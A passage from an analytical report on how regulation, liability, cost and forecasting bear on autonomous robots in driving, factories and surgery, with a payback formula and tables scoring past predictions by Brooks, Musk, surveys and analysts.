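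Software updates add further delay if each one needs a new application. To avoid this, a company can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA, describing what it intends to change, how it will test each change and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Such a plan suits retraining a camera controller on more recordings better than teaching a robot a new kind of cut.

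European device law fits learned robots less well. Gumbs and colleagues argue that it assumes a device stays the same after certification, whereas a learning system may drift or retrain itself. A developer can avoid part of the problem by freezing the policy between approved versions. The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk AI, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). This gives developers more time but leaves them unsure what evidence they will need.

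### Who answers when no human was in control?

While a person supervises a robot, that person tends to bear the legal blame when something goes wrong. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The FDA's current approach similarly treats surgeons as responsible for the safety of the whole procedure.

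Once nobody is supervising the machine, responsibility has to move to a company. Under California's new rules, police can send the manufacturer a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. In Britain, a 2018 law requires a self-driving car's insurer to compensate the victim first, after which it can claim against whoever was at fault. The EU's valet-parking rules hold the manufacturer solely responsible for meeting the technical requirements, even if another company runs the system. A new EU directive counts software as a product, so for products sold from 9 December 2026, an injured person can claim for a defect without proving that the maker was careless.

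Responsibility for an accident is simplest to assign with robotaxis, because one company often builds the driving system and runs the service. A factory accident can involve the robot's maker, the software supplier, the installer and the employer. In surgery, Khanna and colleagues leave open whether the manufacturer, the hospital or the surgeon should be responsible for an autonomous robot's error. Gumbs and colleagues favour sharing responsibility among all three.

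Who is liable for a surgical robot's mistakes affects staffing as well as compensation. A surgeon who will be blamed for them has to watch every movement, so the robot saves none of the surgeon's time. A manufacturer could remove this obstacle by accepting liability, but it would want strong evidence of safety first, because its robots could repeat the same mistake in many hospitals.

### When does a robot pay for itself?

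The payback time of a factory robot, in years, is roughly

*P* / (*H* × (*sw* − *imt*) − *M*)

where *P* is the price, *H* the hours run per year, *s* the robot's speed relative to a worker, *w* the worker's hourly cost, *i* the interventions per hour, *m* the length of each in hours, *t* the technician's hourly cost and *M* the yearly upkeep.

The base case uses the $130,000 price that Epoch AI lists for Figure's humanoid and the 60% of human speed that DYNA's napkin folder reached. It assumes two shifts (4,000 hours a year), labour at $30 an hour, technicians at $45 an hour and upkeep at 10% of the robot's price. It also assumes that the robot handles 180 parts an hour with 99% success and that each failure takes two minutes to fix. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

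| Case | Payback time |
|---|---|
| Base case | 2.7 years |
| 96% success | 8.2 years |
| 99.9% success | 2.2 years |
| One shift instead of two | 7.4 years |
| 25% of human speed | 10 years |
| Half the price | 1.2 years |
| Installation costs as much as the robot | 5.4 years |
| Labour and technicians at a third of the cost | 18 years |

Improving reliability helps the robot's finances a lot up to about 99%, but little after that. Below about 94.5%, the robot would lose money every year because the technician and upkeep would cost more than the labour it saved. Above 99%, a lower price or longer working hours would help more than fewer failures. This does not apply to a station where one failure stops a whole line or lets a faulty product reach a customer, because the formula leaves out both costs.

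By the same formula, cheap labour slows adoption because it lengthens the payback period. Aitu estimates that its sewing robots would pay for themselves in about 18 months. Since Chinese wages are lower than $30 an hour, that implies a much cheaper or faster machine than the one in the base case. The roboticist Daniela Rus told a World Economic Forum audience that a robot able to wash dishes or fold clothes might cost half a million dollars. At that price, with everything else as in the base case, payback would take about 45 years.

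The financial case for autonomy is weaker in surgery as long as the surgeon has to stay in the room. Khanna and colleagues expect autonomous surgical robots to need better hardware and sensors, which would raise the price of machines that many hospitals already can't afford.

### How much delay does each factor add?

The estimates below are rough and start from when a robot does the task reliably. The delays overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total.

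| Sector | Supervision | Approval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Little, because one assistant can serve dozens of cars | Months in American states with rules in place; two to four years where governments are still writing them | Several years to build fleets and open cities |
| Factories | Little above 99% success | Months behind a fence; perhaps one to three years for walking robots near people | One to five years before most buyers see a return |
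| Surgery | Indefinite, until robots can keep a patient stable alone | One to two years for moving a camera; perhaps four to seven for cutting without close oversight | Several years, as hospitals replace expensive equipment slowly |

Approval could be quicker if regulators accepted each other's evidence, which the United Nations rules make easier for cars. In factories, cheaper robots would do most to speed up adoption, and renting could spare small firms the initial cost. Developers of surgical robots could save the most time by collecting data during supervised operations, if they record each time a surgeon takes over and what would probably have happened otherwise. In all three sectors, robots that detected their own failures and called for help in time would need less supervision and be easier for regulators to assess.

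## When do forecasters expect these tasks to be mastered, and how good were past forecasts?

Most past forecasts of when robots would master driving and handling objects were too early, often by many years. A few sceptics predicted that driverless taxis would arrive later than they did. Most current forecasts put large robotaxi fleets at around 2030, but forecasts for factory work and surgery differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

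To be checkable, a forecast must state the task, the operating conditions, the standard of performance and whether it predicts a first demonstration, mastery or wide use. Those events can be more than ten years apart, as they were for driverless cars. For *Predictions for the State of AI and Robotics in 2025* (2014), Pew Research Center asked experts how far AI and robotics would be part of ordinary life by 2025. A common answer was that both would reach nearly every aspect of most people's days. That looks fairly accurate for AI and wrong for robots, but nobody can score it because it doesn't specify the task, conditions, standard or kind of event.

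A checkable forecast would be that by the end of 2030, driverless taxis will carry paying passengers on every public street in Phoenix at all hours, with no more injury crashes per mile than human drivers have there. Very few published forecasts are this specific.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known dates come from a 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The survey received responses from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 21% of those contacted. The table gives the dates by which their combined answers implied a 50% chance of success.

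| Task or job | Standard | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | As well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Early 2022 |
| Assembling any Lego set | From the instructions, with a robot not specialised for it | Late 2024 |
| Driving a truck | Better and more cheaply than a human driver | 2027 |
| Working as a surgeon | Better and more cheaply than a human surgeon | 2053 |

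Only 30 people answered the laundry question and 35 the Lego question, so those dates are rough. Researchers who had studied in different regions agreed much more about trucks than about surgeons. The median forecast for machines to match truck drivers ranged from 10 to 13 years across regions. For surgeons, it was 31 years among those who had studied in Asia, 41 in North America and 46 in Europe.

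The same team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The latest round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), received answers from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those reached. The team defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year of deciding to, and told respondents to ignore adoption. The forecast dates are therefore later than a first promising demonstration, but they don't predict when factories or hospitals would buy the machine.

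Forecasts for most tasks moved only slightly between survey rounds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019 that returned to some of the 2016 respondents, and several of their near-term dates had moved earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the average date for 32 repeated tasks moved one year earlier, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. The date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The 2023 survey followed the launch of ChatGPT, so respondents may have been reacting more to progress in language than in robotics.

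Physical tasks have taken longer than originally forecast. Respondents to the first survey expected laundry folding to be feasible by early 2022. In 2023, researchers still did not consider it feasible, but gave it at least an even chance of becoming so within ten years. They expected a machine to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in about 17 years, around 2040.

### How the question changes the answer

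Grace and colleagues asked about every date in two ways. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of success within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The two questions are logically equivalent, but for machines that outperform people at every task, the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second group put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which wording gives better forecasts, so the researchers averaged the results. The 2016 dates are averages of the same kind.

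Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047, but put the same chance for every *occupation* at 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap, including that respondents thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or that they estimated when machines would be adopted, despite the instructions.

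This matters for the surgery forecast because "surgeon" is an occupation that includes examining patients, deciding whether to operate and dealing with complications. A robot could master clipping and cutting a duct that a surgeon has already exposed long before it could do all of that, so 2053 is not a forecast for such a task. The truck forecast has a similar problem, because a truck that drives itself between two depots on one motorway has mastered a well-defined task but has not replaced a driver who also secures loads and makes deliveries in crowded streets.

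### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that humanoids will learn dexterity from video, reviews the dated predictions he made on 1 January 2018 in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). He concludes that they held up well but were, overall, a little too optimistic.

Most of these predictions have the form "no earlier than" a given year. This is easier to get right than an exact date, because a prediction that something will not happen before 2028 is still correct if it never happens. A few also give a latest date, so they are wrong if the event happens too early or too late. For example, Brooks predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040, though he added "I hope!" to the later date.

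Brooks's clearest mistake was about taxis. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. At the start of 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like this, eight years early, but he doesn't count it as a miss because people help the cars remotely. His summer 2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, adds that Waymo also relies on customer-service agents and on gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open.

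He is right that remote help costs money and that companies originally promised cars that would not need it. But the SAE standard allows remote advice at Level 4, so his forecast was too pessimistic by the usual definition of a driverless taxi.

Another of his taxi forecasts will probably hold. In 2018, Brooks predicted that fewer than 50 of the 100 biggest American cities would have driverless taxis before 2028. In summer 2026 he declared this correct 18 months early, because he expected Waymo to end the year in ten cities and did not think it could reach 50 in 2027. By November Waymo was already in 13 to 15 cities, more than he expected. It would still have to more than triple that number in about a year to reach 50.

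Brooks has also made new forecasts that run to the start of 2036. He expects the dexterity of robots in real use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands", and walking humanoids to remain unsafe near people unless engineers invent new mechanical systems. The dexterity forecast will be hard to score because, as Brooks says, robots could improve markedly and still be pathetic by comparison. A robot could therefore master many factory tasks without proving him wrong. Brooks competes commercially with the makers of humanoids.

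### What companies and analysts predicted

Company targets have a much worse record. Brooks collected 20 predictions about self-driving cars that senior executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. If those 18 had been independent and each had had an even chance of coming true, the probability of all of them failing would have been about 1 in 262,000. They were not independent, because the executives were reacting to the same demonstrations and competing for the same investors, but bad luck is still not a plausible explanation.

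Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in April 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla's robotaxis first carried passengers in 2025. In October 2025, Musk said the Austin fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year, but a month later he spoke of doubling it from about 30. He had also wanted to open in six more cities by the end of 2025, but Brooks reports that Tesla opened in none of them.

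Musk's forecast for factory robots was also too optimistic. In June 2024 he told shareholders that Tesla would probably have more than 1,000 Optimus humanoid robots working in its factories in 2025. In January 2026 he told investors that the factories were not yet using the robots in any material way.

Waymo's short-term forecasts have been more reliable. It promised two new cities for 2025 and opened both. It promised five more for 2026, and New Market Pitch's *Autonomous vehicles* reports that it had reached ten metropolitan areas by February. Waymo will probably miss its broader target of more than 20 cities and a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. In November it was providing somewhat more than half a million rides a week. Its promises about specific cities were probably more accurate because it was already testing cars there, whereas the number of rides also depends on demand,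 the supply of cars and regulators.

Outside analysts have made large errors too. The think tank RethinkX forecast that the number of passenger vehicles on American roads would fall from 247 million in 2020 to 44 million in 2030, and that 60% of those, or about 26 million, would be self-driving electric cars in shared fleets (Electric Cars Report, 2017). Waymo's fleet in November 2026 was nearly 6,000 times smaller than that 26 million. S&P Global Mobility predicted in 2023 that driverless technology would not be in widespread use for another decade. That forecast has held so far despite Waymo's expansion, because Waymo's cars still account for less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive.

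Bank of America projected that companies would ship 90,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030 (Fortune, 2026). Counterpoint estimates that they shipped about 22,000 in the first half of 2026, so they would have to ship about 68,000 in the second half to match the projection.

### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Made in | Situation in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
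| 20 executives' dates for self-driving cars | About 2017 | 18 were due by the end of 2025 and none came true, by Brooks's count | Far too early |
| Musk: over a million robotaxis in 2020 | 2019 | Tesla's service began in 2025 with about 30 cars | Far too early |
| RethinkX: about 26 million shared self-driving cars in the US by 2030 | 2017 | Waymo has 4,488 | Almost certainly far too early |
| AI researchers: robots fold laundry like a shop employee by early 2022 | 2016 | Robots fold well, but published trials do not show shop speed | More than four years too early |
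| AI researchers: robots assemble any Lego set by late 2024 | 2016 | Epoch AI rates furniture assembly, a similar task, at an early research stage | Too early |
| Brooks: no unrestricted driverless city taxis before 2032 | 2018 | Waymo offered them by the end of 2024 | About eight years too late |
| Brooks: fewer than 50 big US cities with driverless taxis before 2028 | 2018 | Waymo serves 13 to 15 | Probably right |
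| S&P Global Mobility: no widespread driverless use for a decade | 2023 | Large services in some cities, a tiny share of all driving | Right so far |
| Musk: over 1,000 Optimus robots in Tesla factories in 2025 | 2024 | Musk said in January 2026 that they were not yet in material use | Too early |
| Waymo: a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026 | 2026 | More than half a million in November | Probably too early |
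| Bank of America: 90,000 humanoids shipped in 2026 | 2026 | About 22,000 in the first half | Probably too high |

The forecast date for truck drivers, 2027, has not arrived yet, but it looks too early for the whole occupation because developers are still working on driverless runs along a few motorway routes.

These verdicts need some caution. Dates by which forecasters see a 50% chance of success should be too early about half the time, so a single miss does not discredit a survey. The selection of forecasts is also uneven, because people remember bold predictions better than dull ones. Still, far more of these forecasts were too optimistic than too pessimistic.

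The most common error is to treat a demonstration as mastery. In 2017, several companies had cars that could complete an impressive drive, and their executives assumed that the remaining work would take a few years. Factory forecasters could now make the same mistake with paid trials. Figure said it had robots with a paying customer from December 2024 (The Robot Report, 2026), but in August 2026 a BMW executive still described the humanoids at its plant as slower than people.

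Forecasters also underestimate rare cases. Brooks describes a lorry delivering a nine-foot load in San Francisco in November 2025. The load stuck out from the side of the lorry, and an empty Waymo car tried three times to squeeze through the gap. Each time, Brooks had to walk towards the car to make it back away, and he thought it could have injured the lorry driver. No forecaster would list this situation in advance, but a city has thousands of equally odd ones, and a company has to deal with most of them before it can remove the human driver.

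Another error is to predict when the technology will be ready without allowing for the time it takes to build and sell the machines. Brooks uses SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket as a yardstick because its launch rate grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for a complex technology. Bank of America's projection requires humanoid shipments to grow by about 90% a year for four years. According to Brooks, one humanoid company's chief executive predicted that the robots would be in 10% of American homes by 2030. That is about 13 million homes, while Bank of America's projection implies only about 2.4 million shipments worldwide from 2026 to 2030. Robots are easier to mass-produce than rockets, so faster growth is possible, but forecasters should explain what would cause it.

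Sceptics tend to err by assuming that progress will stay slow after it has sped up. In summer 2026, Brooks declared two of his other forecasts for 2028 correct early because he had seen no real progress in more than eight years. One was about robots that deliver parcels to the door, and the other was about robots that physically help elderly people. He will probably be right about 2028, but this reasoning is riskier over longer periods if the methods have changed, and learned control has improved a great deal since he made the forecasts in 2018.

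Forecasters of AI's progress on software tasks have recently made the same error. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 AI experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's predictions from spring 2026 of how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best model at the start of the survey managed 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A new model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

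### Current forecasts for driving

Robotaxi forecasts are now fairly close together. Goldman Sachs expects about 35,000 robotaxis on American roads in 2030, with about 8% of the ride-hailing market, a forecast it made when just over 1,500 were in service. Waymo's fleet tripled from 1,500 in May 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026, doubling about every 11 months. At that rate, Waymo alone would reach 35,000 in autumn 2029. The forecast allows for growth slowing to about 65% a year, which seems sensible given that California has just banned Waymo from its freeways.

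Industry respondents to McKinsey's survey *Where to next?* expect robotaxis to operate on a large scale worldwide in 2030. Their dates for most kinds of self-driving are one to two years later than those in a 2023 survey. The World Economic Forum (2025) expects large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, mostly in China and the United States, and expects Europe to remain cautious until at least 2030.

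Forecasters are less optimistic about cars that people can buy than about robotaxis. Goldman Sachs expects Level 4 cars to make up about 2.5% of new sales worldwide in 2030, and Level 3 cars up to 10%, down from an earlier forecast of 12%. A robotaxi company can keep its cars in a few mapped cities and maintain them every day, whereas private owners want to drive anywhere. Goldman Sachs also expects about 25,000 driverless trucks in 2030, which is a bolder forecast than the one for robotaxis because there were only a handful of driverless trucks to start with and they depend on freeways.

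Banks and consultancies have a financial interest in these forecasts, since they advise or trade in the companies involved. But Goldman Sachs and McKinsey have both moved some of their dates later, which suggests they respond to evidence.

### Current forecasts for factories and surgery

Estimates for factory robots vary much more. Bank of America expects humanoid shipments to rise more than thirteenfold by 2030, while McKinsey's *The age of thinking machines* puts most of the growth in robotics between 2035 and 2040. GESDA reports a belief that major breakthroughs in robot hardware will take another 15 years of research and that interaction between people and robots will mature in about half that time.

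On Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts, 112 participants put the chance at 74% that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030. This is plausible, because some humanoids already cost less than that, but the forecast covers price and the ability to learn, not reliability. A robot that learned a task from video but failed at it one time in five could meet the condition and still be useless on most production lines.

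Few forecasts for surgery give dates, and those that do conflict sharply. Musk wrote in April 2025 that robots would surpass good surgeons within a few years and the best surgeons in about five. He has a commercial interest because he heads a company that makes humanoids and co-founded Neuralink, which uses a robot to implant electrodes in the brain. The 2016 survey's date of 2053 is more than 20 years later than Musk's. Neither forecast specifies an operation, a type of patient or an injury rate.

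General AI forecasts are no substitute for forecasts of these specific tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's median date for artificial general intelligence is 2050, if it arrives this century, but the definition covers only mainly non-physical work. A forecaster could expect software to outperform nearly every office worker by 2035 and still doubt that a robot could expose a bile duct.

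| Sector | Forecaster | Forecast | What it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Goldman Sachs | 35,000 US robotaxis in 2030 | Growing use in chosen cities |
| Driving | McKinsey | Robotaxis on a large scale worldwide in 2030 | Wide use |
| Driving | World Economic Forum | Large numbers in 40 to 80 cities by 2035 | Wide use |
| Driving | Brooks | No driverless taxis on all streets of Greenwich Village, New York, before 2035 | Mastery in difficult conditions |
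| Factories | Bank of America | 1.2 million humanoids shipped in 2030 | Sales, for any purpose |
| Factories | McKinsey | Most growth between 2035 and 2040 | Wide use |
| Factories | Brooks | Dexterous hands generally available between 2030 and 2040 | Wide availability |
| Skilled manual work | AI researchers, 2023 | Robots able to wire a new house around 2040 | Feasibility |
| Surgery | Musk, 2025 | Robots better than the best surgeons by about 2030 | Mastery |
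| Surgery | AI researchers, 2016 | Surgeon's job automatable by 2053 | Feasibility of a whole occupation |

Most of the disagreement among driving forecasts arises because they date different milestones. The 35,000 robotaxis that Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2030 would be a large business but only about one in 7,000 American passenger vehicles. That forecast could therefore be right even if S&P Global Mobility is also right that driverless cars will not be widespread before 2033. Brooks's forecast for Greenwich Village, with its narrow and crowded streets, could be right as well.

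In factories, part of the gap has the same cause. Bank of America counts every humanoid shipped, including those bought for research and entertainment, and a shipped robot may not do useful work. But forecasters also disagree about hands. Optimists expect dexterity to improve with more data, as language models did, while Brooks thinks the data do not capture touch. Many well-defined factory tasks, such as moving parts between containers, do not require such dexterity, so robots could master them years before the hands Brooks has in mind are available.

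Forecasts for surgery differ in both the task they cover and how soon they expect robots to master it. The 2016 respondents had not seen robots trained with machine learning complete a stage of an operation, so their date may be too late even for a surgeon's whole job. Musk's date leaves about five years to develop the technology and to show that robots outperform the best surgeons. Showing this would take trials on thousands of patients, so a robot that was only ready for those trials in 2030 would miss his forecast.
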